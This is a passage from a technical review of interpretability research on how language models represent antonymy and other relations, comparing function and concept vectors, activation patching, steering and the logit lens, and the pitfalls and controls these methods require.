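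| Open-ended, French | *su* +31, *dou* +27, *frais* +5 | *sweet* +54, *fresh* +9, *bland* +3 |
| Multiple-choice, English | opening bracket +53, *A* +1 | *sweet* +35, *fresh* +12, *bland* +4 |

The concept vector makes *sweet* the most likely answer, or close to it, in every row, and the other words it promotes are also opposites of *salty*. The function vector does this only when it comes from the matching format.

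However, the function vector from French prompts did transfer the relation. *Su* and *dou* are probably the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, which both mean "sweet", and *frais* means "fresh". The model gave an antonym in the wrong language. $\Delta P$ measures only the English answer, so this counts as a failure. In the two larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the French answers almost as much as vectors from French prompts did. Opiełka and colleagues infer that these vectors carry a general signal for a foreign language. The French words in the prompt would then determine which language the model uses.

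The higher probability for the bracket in the multiple-choice row is not evidence for or against a transfer of antonymy, because every multiple-choice answer follows a bracket, whatever the relation. The prompts that supplied the vector already ended with an opening bracket, and the next token there was a letter. The vector therefore seems to make the model start a multiple-choice answer rather than repeat the prediction from its source prompt. Letting the steered model write past the bracket would show whether it then chose an opposite.

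This result is for one word, at the layer where each kind of vector worked best in the matching format, but the wider results follow the same pattern. Across relations, function vectors had the largest effects when the formats matched and often lost much of their effect when they did not, especially when they came from multiple-choice prompts. A few relations in some models were exceptions. Concept vectors had smaller effects in the matching format but more often kept them in the others. They also had a lower KL divergence in all four models, by a wider margin for multiple-choice prompts than for French ones. The concept vector for *salty* added between 35 and 54 points, so weakness alone cannot explain its consistency.

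### Starting a task or strengthening it

Concept vectors had almost no effect on zero-shot prompts, where function vectors work well. Opiełka and colleagues propose that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one that the prompt already contains. The mixed prompts contain three pairs of opposites, so a concept vector can strengthen antonymy there, but a zero-shot prompt has no example pairs to establish the relation.

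A difference in strength between the function vector and the concept vector could also produce these results. Suppose later layers carry out the task with the strongest signal, as long as that signal is at least 1. In a mixed prompt, the signal might be 0.9 for antonyms and 1.1 for translation. A vector that adds 0.3 to the antonym signal raises it to 1.2, and the model gives the antonym. In a zero-shot prompt, where the signal starts at 0, the same vector is too weak to start the task, but a vector that adds 1.2 is strong enough. One test is to scale down the function vector until its effect on mixed prompts matches the concept vector's. If it still worked on zero-shot prompts, the vectors would differ in kind, not only in strength.

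Concept vectors might also work by suppressing translation. The mixed prompts contain only two tasks, so anything that weakens translation will favour antonyms. For example, the vector might make the model answer in English. The researchers tested this with Spanish prompts that mix antonym pairs such as *norte* and *sur* (north and south) with translations into English, and end with a word such as *vivo* (alive). The right answer is the Spanish antonym *muerto* (dead). Concept vectors from English prompts made the Spanish antonym more likely, whereas a signal to answer in English would have favoured the English translation. Both kinds of vector had smaller effects than in the original test, but concept vectors were again more consistent.

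The Spanish test does not rule out a general signal against translation, because translation was again the only competitor. The researchers do not report a control using a concept vector for another relation, such as synonymy. If the synonym vector also raised *sweet* after *salty*, the antonym vector's effect would not depend on its representing antonymy. The choice of heads makes this less likely, because the researchers selected heads whose outputs differ between relations.

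Opiełka and colleagues also leave open whether the two sets of heads work together. The concept vector heads might detect the relation and pass it to the function vector heads, which start the task. Or the concept vector heads might be part of a backup mechanism that the model rarely needs. The two sets lie in similar layers, which limits how much information one can pass to the other.

### Patching from one format into another

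The researchers also used activation patching to test transfer between formats. They averaged a head's output over working prompts in one format and patched the average into a corrupted prompt in another. The table shows the results for Llama 70B. "Largest effect" is the highest average indirect effect of any head. The last two columns show how many of the five heads with the largest effects also belong to the function vector or the concept vector.

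| Source format | Target format | Largest effect | In function vector | In concept vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, French | Open-ended, English | 0.41 | 4 | 0 |
| Multiple-choice | Open-ended, English | 0.23 | 3 | 0 |
| Open-ended, English | Open-ended, French | 0.22 | 4 | 0 |
| Multiple-choice | Open-ended, French | 0.12 | 4 | 0 |
| Open-ended, English | Multiple-choice | 0.02 | 2 | 0 |
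| Open-ended, French | Multiple-choice | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

No concept vector head appears in any row. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vector heads are the main causal mechanism in every format, even though their outputs depend on the format. The evidence for this is good when the target is open-ended, but for multiple-choice targets the largest effects are only 0.01 and 0.02, too small for the ranking of heads to mean much.

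Those small effects do not show that open-ended activations are useless for multiple-choice questions. The table does not include patching from one multiple-choice prompt to another, which might also have little effect. A model that simply chose the most closely related option would often be right even on a corrupted prompt, leaving few errors for patching to correct.

The second row is more surprising. A head's output from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right open-ended answer by 0.23 on average, although the function vector from those prompts mostly promoted a bracket after *salty*. One difference between patching and steering is the size of the change. Patching replaces one head's output with another of ordinary size, while the remaining heads still carry the open-ended format. Steering adds the outputs of five heads at ten times their size, which also amplifies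 any format information they contain. The two formats could therefore share a code for the relation that is usable at ordinary size but hard to see when amplified this much.

### How far steering departs from normal activity

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) measured how large an effective dose is. They used function vectors for past tenses in a Qwen model and for English-to-Spanish translation in a Llama model, at settings chosen for their strong effect. For 64 new prompts in each model, they measured how much the last token's activation differed between the prompt with correct examples and the same prompt with shuffled answers. The effective dose was 77 times the typical difference in Qwen and 26 times in Llama.

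They then tried to repair the shuffled prompts in several ways. As a reference, they patched in the last token's activation from the correct prompt at the steering layer and every later one, which produced the right answer on all 64 prompts. They measured how much each intervention favoured the right answer over an alternative, as a share of the reference effect.

| Intervention at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
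|---|---|---|
| Patch in the activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the function vector, scaled to the normal difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add the function vector at the effective dose | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Add a random direction or other vectors of that size | 0.175 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |

Neither the model's own activation nor a function vector of ordinary size had much effect. Shih and colleagues conclude that steering can succeed without recreating the state the model normally reaches at that layer.

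The patched activation may have failed because Shih and colleagues used layers 7 and 8, which suited the function vector. The last token may not have gathered much information from the examples by then. Hendel and colleagues, who did change a model's task by replacing one activation, searched for the layer where the replacement worked best. The normal difference between correct and shuffled prompts is small partly because they contain the same words and shuffled prompts still hint at the task, so the ratios of 77 and 26 would probably be lower in a comparison with zero-shot prompts.

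The last row of the table is relevant to the control missing from the mixed prompts. In Llama, only the function vector for the right task helped much. In Qwen, three other vectors, including the function vector for a different task, helped at least as much as that one, though a random direction helped less. A vector can therefore make the right answer more likely without containing the right relation, but whether this happens depends on the model.

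Shih and colleagues also tested whether a task continues after the function vector that started it is removed. They added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one, across two models and four word tasks. When they subtracted it soon after adding it, the task-specific effect disappeared. The vector therefore seems to work only if it stays in the residual stream for many layers.

A vector can also raise average accuracy while performing the wrong task. The forum post *The imposters among us* describes vectors for naming the month $k$ months later, taken from examples that used only a few different months. The worst set of vectors raised average accuracy from 0.08 to 0.26, but 95% of the outputs were a month next to the one in the question, whatever the value of $k$. Such an answer can be correct only when $k$ is 1 or 11. The post recommends counting how often the output fits the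 intended task and how often it fits a likely alternative. For antonyms, the alternatives would include synonyms and other associated words. The *salty* results pass an informal version of this check, because *fresh* and *bland* rose along with *sweet*.

### Eight ways to ask for an antonym

Nadaf used prompts that differ less from one another than those of Opiełka and colleagues, and found much better transfer. Nadaf tested the base and instruction-following versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on 12 tasks, including antonyms, synonyms and hypernyms. The eight antonym templates include "The opposite of X is", "antonym(X) =", "What is the antonym of X?" and "Antonym relation: X maps to". Testing transfer from each template to every other gave 56 transfers per task in each model, and 4,032 in total.

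Each vector was the average activation on 15 prompts with five solved examples each, minus the average for the same 15 inputs without examples. The test used 50 prompts without examples and the best layer and steering strength found in a search. An output counted as correct if the right answer appeared in its first five tokens.

In the base version of Llama, the antonym vector had an average accuracy of 0.738 on the template it came from and 0.744 on the other seven. Plurals also transferred without loss (0.845 and 0.887), while synonyms scored low in both cases (0.357 and 0.316). Accuracy fell most for translation into Spanish, from 0.833 to 0.656. Similarity in style between the source and target made no difference. For example, transfers between two questions worked no better on average than transfers from a question to a formula.

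The averages hide large differences between templates. With its own vector, "Given the word X, the antonym is" reached an accuracy of 0.92, while "X has the opposite meaning of" reached only 0.10. Vectors that were more accurate on their own template also tended to be more accurate on others, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.93 in the six models. Nadaf concludes that most failed transfers come from weak source vectors rather than incompatible templates.

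The antonym scores need a baseline, because every template already asks for an antonym.

| Model | No examples | Five examples | Vector, same template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.738 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.870 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.867 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.880 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.740 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.780 |

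In base Llama, the vector raised the score from 0.46 to about 0.74. The gain is much larger in Mistral, but the vector may mainly make that model give a one-word answer straight away. Without the vector, Mistral almost never gives an antonym within five tokens when asked for "the antonym". Since it is a capable model, it probably starts its reply in some other way. In Gemma, the vector beat five real examples, perhaps because Nadaf reports the best result over many layers and doses.

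Results ranged most widely for hypernyms. Steering accuracy was 0.085 in base Llama and 0.902 in base Gemma, close to the same models' accuracy with five examples (0.09 and 0.92). This supports Nadaf's view that the vectors redirect abilities the model already has rather than add new ones.

For antonyms alone, cosine similarity predicted transfer only slightly better than in Nadaf's comparison across tasks. The correlation between the similarity of two templates' vectors and the success of the transfer was 0.05 in base Llama and 0.14 to 0.34 in the Gemma and Mistral models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern outside word relations. For the same target behaviour, vectors from seven types of prompt had pairwise similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 but similar average effects.

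### Why the two studies disagree

Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors often fail to transfer, whereas Nadaf found that they transfer almost without loss. The most important difference is how the prompts specify the task. Nadaf's antonym templates are all open-ended English prompts that name the relation, so the vector only has to make the model act on the request. The mixed prompts used by Opiełka and colleagues don't name the relation, and they include two later examples that point to another task.

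Nadaf also transfers each task's vector only to prompts for the same task. A vector that carried only the instruction "answer the question with one word" could therefore score well on antonyms and would transfer perfectly between templates. Todd and colleagues provide better evidence that such vectors can carry the relation itself, because their antonym vector produced antonyms even in a sentence that asked for a synonym.

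Nadaf's method may also have made the vectors more stable. Both averages in the subtraction come from the same template, so anything the template adds equally with and without examples cancels out. Suppose the activation is (1, 5) with examples and (0, 5) without them, where the first number stands for the task and the second for the template. The difference is (1, 0), so the template's contribution is removed. Opiełka and colleagues add up the heads' outputs without subtracting anything, so their vectors keep any information about the format in those outputs.

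The two results are therefore compatible. A vector can still work when an open-ended English question is reworded but fail when it comes from a multiple-choice prompt. It is unclear how much of the failure would remain if the format's contribution were also subtracted from the multiple-choice vectors.

### Steering when the answer is not readable

Nadaf also compared steering with the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It passes an earlier layer's activation $h_\ell$ through the model's own output step, which rescales the activation and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$ to give each token a score:

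$$\text{scores}_\ell = W_U \, \text{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

If *cold* has the highest score at layer 20 for "The opposite of hot is", the answer can be decoded at that layer. The method needs no training, so it cannot memorise labels as a probe can. However, it can miss information that the model encodes in a form its output matrix does not decode.

Nadaf expected steering to fail wherever the logit lens found no answer. For each of the 72 combinations of task and model, Nadaf counted steering as successful if it was right more than 10% of the time. The lens was successful if it placed the right token among its top ten on more than 10% of unsteered prompts at the best layer. Both succeeded in 58 cases, only steering in ten, only the lens in three, and neither in one. For capital cities in base Llama, steering accuracy reached 88% on the best template, but the lens never found more than 5.6% of the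 answers. Nadaf infers that the vectors carry instructions for a computation, not the answers themselves.

The lens found between 18% and 77% of antonyms, depending on the model, so antonyms are not among the ten exceptions. The only semantic relations among the exceptions are hypernyms in base Llama and synonyms in the instruction-following Mistral, and the synonyms narrowly missed the threshold at 9.1%.

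It is also less surprising that steering works where the lens finds no answer, because Nadaf applied the lens to prompts without steering, on which base Llama named the capital only 8% of the time. A model that is not about to name the capital need not have computed that answer, and steering can make it do so. Nadaf also applied the lens to steered prompts, but in base Llama it still found at most 7.8% of the capitals at any layer. This is hard to reconcile with the steered model's accuracy of 0.88, because at the last layer the lens shows the model's next-token prediction. The most likely explanation is a difference in scoring, since the lens is scored on only one token, whereas the steered model could give the answer anywhere in its first five tokens.

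Nadaf then trained a small neural network as a more powerful decoder, with a control task of the kind Hewitt and Liang proposed. The network recovered the answers in five of the ten cases, so some of the information was present in a form the output matrix could not decode. Its failures in the other five are weak evidence that the information was absent, because it can miss answers that the logit lens finds. For antonyms in base Llama, it found 7.9% of the answers, compared with 62.1% for the logit lens. The network had to learn the link between activations and output words from fewer than a hundred word pairs, and many of the test answers may never have appeared in training.

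In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found nearly the opposite of Nadaf's result. In five models tested on 24 sets of prompts with two possible answers each, the logit lens's accuracy at its best layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. For a set of word transformations that includes "The opposite of hot is", steering in Gemma 2 2B also worked best at the layers where the lens was most accurate. The lens's accuracy was zero in the first 16 of the model's 26 layers and peaked at 51% near the end.

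Billa steers towards a single answer, while Nadaf steers towards a relation. Billa's vector for an answer, such as *cold*, is the average activation on prompts with that answer minus the average on prompts with other answers. It pushes the model towards a particular token, so it should work where the output matrix can decode it. Nadaf's vector has to produce a different answer for each input, so later layers must combine it with the input word. In base Llama, the antonym vector worked best at layer 11 of 32 on average. Across Nadaf's tasks, answers typically became readable about 12 layers after the best layer for steering. This fits the earlier evidence that a function vector acts like a switch. The logit lens works well for finding where a model holds an answer but poorly for finding where it holds a relation.

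### Function vectors for negation

A steering vector for antonyms has to work on new words, and one for a relation inside a sentence also has to work on new sentences. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) tested this with negation in GPT-J and Qwen3 4B. The two tasks were to find the negating word in a sentence and to find its scope, the part of the sentence it affects. In "I do not call customer service often", the negating word is *not*, and its scope is "call customer service often".

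They built function vectors from prompts with ten solved examples and added them to the model's activations on new sentences without examples. The test sentences contained word combinations absent from the training set. Like Todd and colleagues, they tested the vectors only on items that the model answered correctly with ten examples. They also tried task vectors, which replace the whole activation at the last token.

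The vectors did poorly on scope, with accuracies between 0% and 50% depending on the model and the form of the answer. The model had to copy out the affected words, put brackets around them, or give only the last of them. Without steering, Qwen's accuracy with ten examples was 76.0% for copying, 69.8% for brackets and 32.6% for the last word, although all three answers depend on the same scope. GPT-J scored 56.9%, 22.6% and 24.5%. The form of the answer therefore affects accuracy even without a vector, and a vector's low accuracy may reflect the difficulty of writing the answer as well as the lack of a stable code for scope.

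When the task was to find the negating word, the vectors recovered about 90% of the correct answers in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen. Yanaka and Yamamoto conclude that the models form a reliable vector for this task, as they do for antonyms. But always answering *not* would have been right for 64.7% of the test sentences, slightly above either model's accuracy with ten examples (62.0% and 64.3%). A vector that simply made *not* more likely could therefore score well without helping the model find the negating word. The task vectors worked best in late layers, where little processing remains and the replaced activation may already contain the answer, which gives this explanation some support.

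## What can probing, patching and steering fail to show?

Like the negation results, experiments on antonyms and other relations can mislead, often for reasons that have little to do with language. Patching and steering, unlike probes, change the model's own computation, so they reveal causal effects. But an effect can be missing, too large or in the wrong direction for reasons that can't be seen from the main reported number.

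### Heads that matter only together

Average indirect effects come from patching one attention head at a time into a corrupted prompt. Suppose a model gives the right answer only when two heads both carry the right signal. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when heads 1 and 2 carry it and 0 when they do not:

$$P(\text{right answer}) = 0.1 + 0.8\,ab$$

On the corrupted prompt, $a$ and $b$ are both 0, so the probability is 0.1. Patching head 1 alone makes $a = 1$ but leaves $b$ at 0, so the probability stays at 0.1. Patching head 2 alone also leaves the probability at 0.1. Each head therefore has an indirect effect of zero, although patching both raises the probability to 0.9.

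Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, starting from a working prompt and replacing a head's output with its output from the corrupted prompt. The table shows how much the probability changes in each direction if the model needs both heads, if either head is enough, and if their contributions add up.

| Arrangement | One head patched into the corrupted prompt | Both patched in | One head corrupted in the working prompt | Both corrupted |
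|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads needed | 0 | +0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Either head enough | +0.8 | +0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Contributions add up | +0.4 | +0.8 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls these arrangements AND, OR and ADDER gates. It shows that each direction of patching fully recovers two of the three, missing either the AND gates or the OR gates. Todd and colleagues patched into corrupted prompts, so their ranking could omit heads that help with antonyms only in combination. This is one possible reason patching does not pick out the concept vector heads.

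Such heads exist in real models. GPT-2 small completes a standard test prompt, "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", with *Mary*. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, examined nine heads that help the model notice the repeated name. All nine ranked among the 26 most important of the model's 144 heads when they corrupted one head at a time in working prompts, but eight fell out of the top 26 when they patched one head at a time into corrupted prompts. The corrupted prompts contained no repeated name, so the other heads had nothing to combine with the patched signal.

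How much the two directions disagree depends on the prompts. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between them was 0.996 for a verb agreement task in which the working and corrupted prompts differed by one word. For the names, it was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the disagreement is small when the two prompts produce similar activations, or when later layers respond almost linearly. Antonym prompts with shuffled answers keep the same words but change which ones go together, so the size of their disagreement is hard to guess.

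Testing every combination of heads is impractical because GPT-J's heads form about 100,000 pairs and nearly 15 million groups of three. But patching single heads in both directions takes only twice as many runs as patching in one direction, and a large difference between a head's two scores shows that its effect depends on the rest of the model. The difference does not identify the other heads involved, so researchers would still have to test some groups, but they could start with groups that include a head with a large difference.

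### Other components can compensate for a missing one

The "either head enough" row of the table describes a model with a backup head. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that a model's remaining layers can also change what they do when one layer is disabled. They disabled single attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than usual, and some late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less.

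In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Removing a layer that normally adds 2 points to the right answer's score would therefore lower the final score by only 0.6. Earlier researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate this way from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

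*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example at the level of attention heads. In GPT-2 small, three heads do much of the copying of *Mary* to the end of the sentence about the store. Removing all three lowers the model's preference for *Mary* over *John* only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly triple their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held the backups at their normal outputs, the preference fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the change in the backups hid some of the effect of removing the three heads.

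Not every head labeled "backup" behaves this way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the backup heads had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were present. Another's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the main heads were absent.

Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads did little harm in larger models, perhaps partly because other heads compensated. Such compensation less easily explains their other main result, the damage from removing function vector heads, because it makes a removal look less harmful.

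McGrath and colleagues point out that compensation is usually partial, so removing a component still gives some indication of its importance. Gong and colleagues look for the backups by measuring the effect of removing each head, both in the intact model and after removing the main heads, and ranking the heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The procedure needs a list of main heads, which for antonyms could be the function vector heads.

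### Patching can open a pathway the model does not use

Researchers sometimes patch only one direction of an activation instead of the whole vector. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations from two prompts and $v$ has length 1, the patched activation is

$$h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can produce a convincing effect from a direction that doesn't have that effect in normal processing. Suppose an activation has two entries and is (2, 0) for an antonym prompt and (−2, 0) for a synonym prompt. Later layers ignore the first entry. They would give an antonym if the second entry were positive, but it is 0 for both prompts, and the model chooses between antonyms and synonyms somewhere else.

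Now let $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and patch from the antonym prompt into the synonym prompt. The difference in projections is $2\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds (2, 2) and the activation becomes (0, 2). The second entry was 0 on both prompts but is now positive, and the model answers with an antonym. The direction $v$ only combines an entry that differs between the prompts with another that can affect the answer, but this result makes it seem to encode the relation. Replacing the whole activation with (2, 0) would have had no effect, because the second entry would still be 0.

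Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in one MLP layer of GPT-2 small to change the model's answer to sentences like the one about Mary and John. The direction appeared to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes very little to the task. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that passed further tests of its role, and they argue that patching the residual stream is less prone to this kind of misleading result.

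Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply, arguing that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations that seem intuitively right. Part of the disagreement is about how to describe the same facts. In the example, patching along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ raises the second entry by 2, and patching along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ lowers it by 2. One could say that the model uses both directions and that their effects always cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility in principle but consider it unlikely in so many layers. Under either description, the patch separates two changes that normally occur together, so its effect does not show what the model does without the patch.

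In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose comparison with the whole activation as a general check on patching results. They prove that when an activation is the sum of orthogonal parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction. In a small Qwen model that judged film reviews, patching a trained direction in the final activation changed the answer three times as much as replacing the entire activation.

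Most of this excess came from the training objective, which rewarded an ever larger effect. In 14 models, the excess mostly disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of patching the whole activation. But patching the whole activation at one token can have too little effect if other tokens still carry the old information, so for sites inside the network they also patched a second region of the sentence at the same time.

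Function vectors and concept vectors are not trained to have the largest possible effect, but researchers do choose the layer, the dose and sometimes the number of heads that work best. The function vectors that Shih and colleagues tested had a larger effect than the complete activation at the same layer, which is the same warning sign seen in the trained directions.

### Many different vectors can produce the same behaviour

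Suppose a later layer produces an antonym whenever two entries of its input vector sum to at least 1, and the model normally represents antonymy by adding (0.5, 0.5) to those entries. Adding (1, 0) or (0, 1) also works, though these two vectors are orthogonal and the model uses neither. A researcher who found (1, 0) by steering would have found a way to trigger antonyms, but not the model's own representation of antonymy.

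The number of alternatives grows with the number of dimensions. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner's collection of more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors with the same effect, which made a model write computer code, is less surprising in this light. Suppose that a later layer responds only to the activation's projection on a direction $w$ of length 1. For any set of orthogonal vectors $v_i$ of length 1,

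$$\sum_i (w \cdot v_i)^2 \leq 1$$

If 800 of them have equal projections on $w$, each projection can be as large as $1/\sqrt{800}$, or about 0.035. At about 28 times the dose, each vector would then have the same effect as $w$. Real layers respond nonlinearly and to many directions, so this is not an estimate for any actual model. But a large dose weakens the case that a vector is the model's own, because even a direction almost unrelated to $w$ can work if the dose is large enough.

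Steering results alone cannot settle whether a representation is format-invariant. If antonym vectors from English and French prompts both work, the model may have one code for antonymy or two codes that the same later layers can use. Researchers who only want to control the output do not need to know which. To identify the model's own code, researchers would have to show that ordinary antonym and synonym prompts differ along the vector, that a change of that size is enough to affect the answer, and that removing the difference worsens the model's performance.

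### Averages can hide examples pushed the wrong way

The average effect of a steering vector can look like a success even when the vector makes the right answer less likely on many prompts. For example, if a vector raises the probability of the right antonym by 0.40 on 70 prompts and lowers it by 0.20 on 30 others, the average change is still +0.22.

In 2024, Tan and colleagues found that steering vectors that worked on average often had little effect on individual examples or pushed them in the wrong direction, and that some behaviours could not be steered at all. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis posted online in February 2026, looks for the cause of this unreliability in Llama 2 7B, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality.

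A steering vector of this kind is the average of many differences, each between the activation for an answer that shows the behaviour and the activation for one that does not. The thesis found that steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions. For example, the differences (1, 0), (1, 0.2) and (−1, 0) average about (0.33, 0.07), which points in roughly the same direction as the first two but nearly opposite to the third. Steering was also more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were well separated along the vector. The thesis concludes that a single added direction is too simple to capture some behaviours.

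These questions are about personality, not word meanings, but researchers could easily repeat the first measurement for antonyms. Before steering, they could check how closely the activations from individual prompts match their average. They could then report the mean change, along with how many words had better results with the vector and how many had worse.

A direction can even detect a concept well but steer the model away from it. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found this in 15 combinations of model and concept in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*. The directions separated examples with the concept from those without it, and pointed towards the examples with it, but adding them made the model express the concept less. Reversing the sign of such vectors improved one steering method by up to 138%.

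The features that Diera and Scherp injected to change a probe's labels to "antonym" might even make the model itself less likely to produce antonyms.

### The same vector can have opposite effects in two prompts

A vector's effect also depends on the activation researchers add it to. Suppose the score of an answer is the product of the activation's two entries, $h_1 h_2$. Adding (1, 0) changes the score by $h_2$, so the same vector raises the score by 2 if $h_2 = 2$ and lowers it by 2 if $h_2 = -2$.

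Shu (2026), in *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, observed such a reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The experiments use prompts that state facts about named people, such as "Rachel is orange. Simon is purple. The color of Rachel is". The relation is whether the two people have the same colour or different ones. Unlike antonymy, it is not part of what the words mean and can change from one prompt to the next.

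Shu made a vector by averaging the activations that distinguish "same" from "different" over 128 groups of names. The second kind of prompt began with a code (*crimson* and *cherry* mean red; *navy* and *denim* mean blue) and asked for a person's colour category. In both kinds of prompt, Shu then shifted the activation at the queried name by the same amount along the vector and measured the change in the model's preference for the right colour over the other person's colour.

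| Model | Change with plain colours | Change with the code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | +0.00004 | +0.00007 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.00304 | −0.00223 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +0.00395 | +0.00145 |

The reversal in Qwen is statistically clear, since neither confidence interval includes zero, but it is tiny. A change of 0.003 in this score alters the odds of the right colour by only 0.3%. The other two models had no reversal. The two kinds of prompt differ in wording, length and answer words, so the experiment cannot show which difference caused the reversal.

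Another test showed that the vector was more than noise. Shu removed the same/different signal from prompts with new names and put back a signal estimated from other names. In all three models, this brought the output closer to its original value than putting back a reversed signal or a random one of equal length. So a code for a relation can work for new words and still affect the answer differently in a new kind of prompt.

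None of this evidence shows that antonym vectors reverse, and the one Todd and colleagues tested did not reverse in any sentence they list. But Shu's result means that good performance on new words is not evidence of good performance in new formats, so researchers have to test both.

### Controls that rule out other explanations

The simplest control is a random vector of the same length. If it changes the answer as much as the antonym vector does, the effect comes from disturbing the model rather than from the relation. But a random vector is a weak control because it is nearly orthogonal to almost everything the model uses. A vector for the wrong relation is a stricter one because it also contains whatever the two tasks share, such as the signal to answer with a single word.

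In *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, Shan (2026) used both controls. The tasks were to give the next, previous or mirror-image item in a sequence of 16 numbers, letters or four-digit binary strings. In the successful case, Shan subtracted Qwen2.5-7B's activations for "next" on a number from its activations for "previous", then added the difference to its activations on a prompt that asked for the next letter. For the letter *i*, this should move the model's answer from *j* towards *h*.

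The vector moved the model 55% of the way from its preference on "next" prompts to its preference on "previous" prompts. Random vectors of equal length produced a shift of about 3 percentage points, and a vector for the wrong operation produced a shift of about 29, so 27 points were specific to the operation. If random vectors had been the only control, the specific effect would have looked almost twice as large.

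Shan also specified in advance the 36 candidates to test (every combination of two prompt wordings, three pairs of sequences and six changes of operation), the criteria for success and a correction for multiple comparisons. Shan did not open a second set of inputs until the results from the first were final. Five candidates passed on the first set and three on the second, but only one passed on both. If Shan had used only the first set, the study would have counted all five as successes.

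One of the 36 candidates succeeded, but most never reached the causal test because the model could not do the tasks accurately enough. Only six qualified on the second set. Shan kept the plan in a private record instead of a public registry, so outsiders have to trust that it did not change. Repeating the successful test with different software gave the same numbers, which checks the code but adds no new data.

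The antonym studies could adopt this design. Researchers could choose the heads, layer and dose using some of the words and two of the formats, and write down what would count as success. They would then test the vector once on new words in the third format, with a synonym vector as the control.

Such a test would show whether the vector is sufficient to produce antonyms in those prompts, but not whether the model needs it. A head can be sufficient but unnecessary if another head is also enough on its own, or necessary but insufficient if the model needs both. Researchers therefore have to both add and remove components, in groups as well as individually. Gong and colleagues tested their backup heads both ways. Adding the backups to an isolated circuit made its response to losing the main heads more like the full model's, cutting the difference from 0.47 to 0.24. Removing them along with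 the main heads had a similar effect on the output to removing the backups earlier researchers identified.

Removing a component can also exaggerate its importance. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads known to handle the sentence about Mary and John lowered the model's preference for the right name by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Without the 26, the remaining heads pushed the model towards the wrong name. In tests of antonyms, it would be useful to also remove the same component while the model gives synonyms of the same words. Equal damage to both tasks would suggest that the component helps the model follow examples in general.

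### How far the results extend to larger models

The largest models in the antonym experiments are Llama 2 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which have about 70 billion parameters each. Most of the detailed work used models with fewer than 10 billion, including GPT-J, Pythia, Gemma 2, Mistral and the smaller Llama and Qwen models. The main exception is Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose developer traced how it processes one adjective in three languages. Much of the evidence about joint effects and backup heads comes from GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters.

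The basic limits of these methods do not depend on a model's size. In a model of any size, patching one head will miss an effect that requires two, and a space with more dimensions has room for more orthogonal vectors. Some of these problems may still be more common in larger models, since the two directions of patching agreed less in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small, but two small models are not enough to establish a trend.

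Findings about particular representations are harder to extend. Some held across a wide range of model sizes. For example, Opiełka and colleagues found that the top heads for function vectors differed from those for concept vectors, both in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and in models about ten times as large. Other findings, such as Shu's reversal and the success of Nadaf's hypernym vectors, varied between models of similar size. If models of similar size can differ this much, results from a 70-billion-parameter model are a weak guide to a much larger one with different training.

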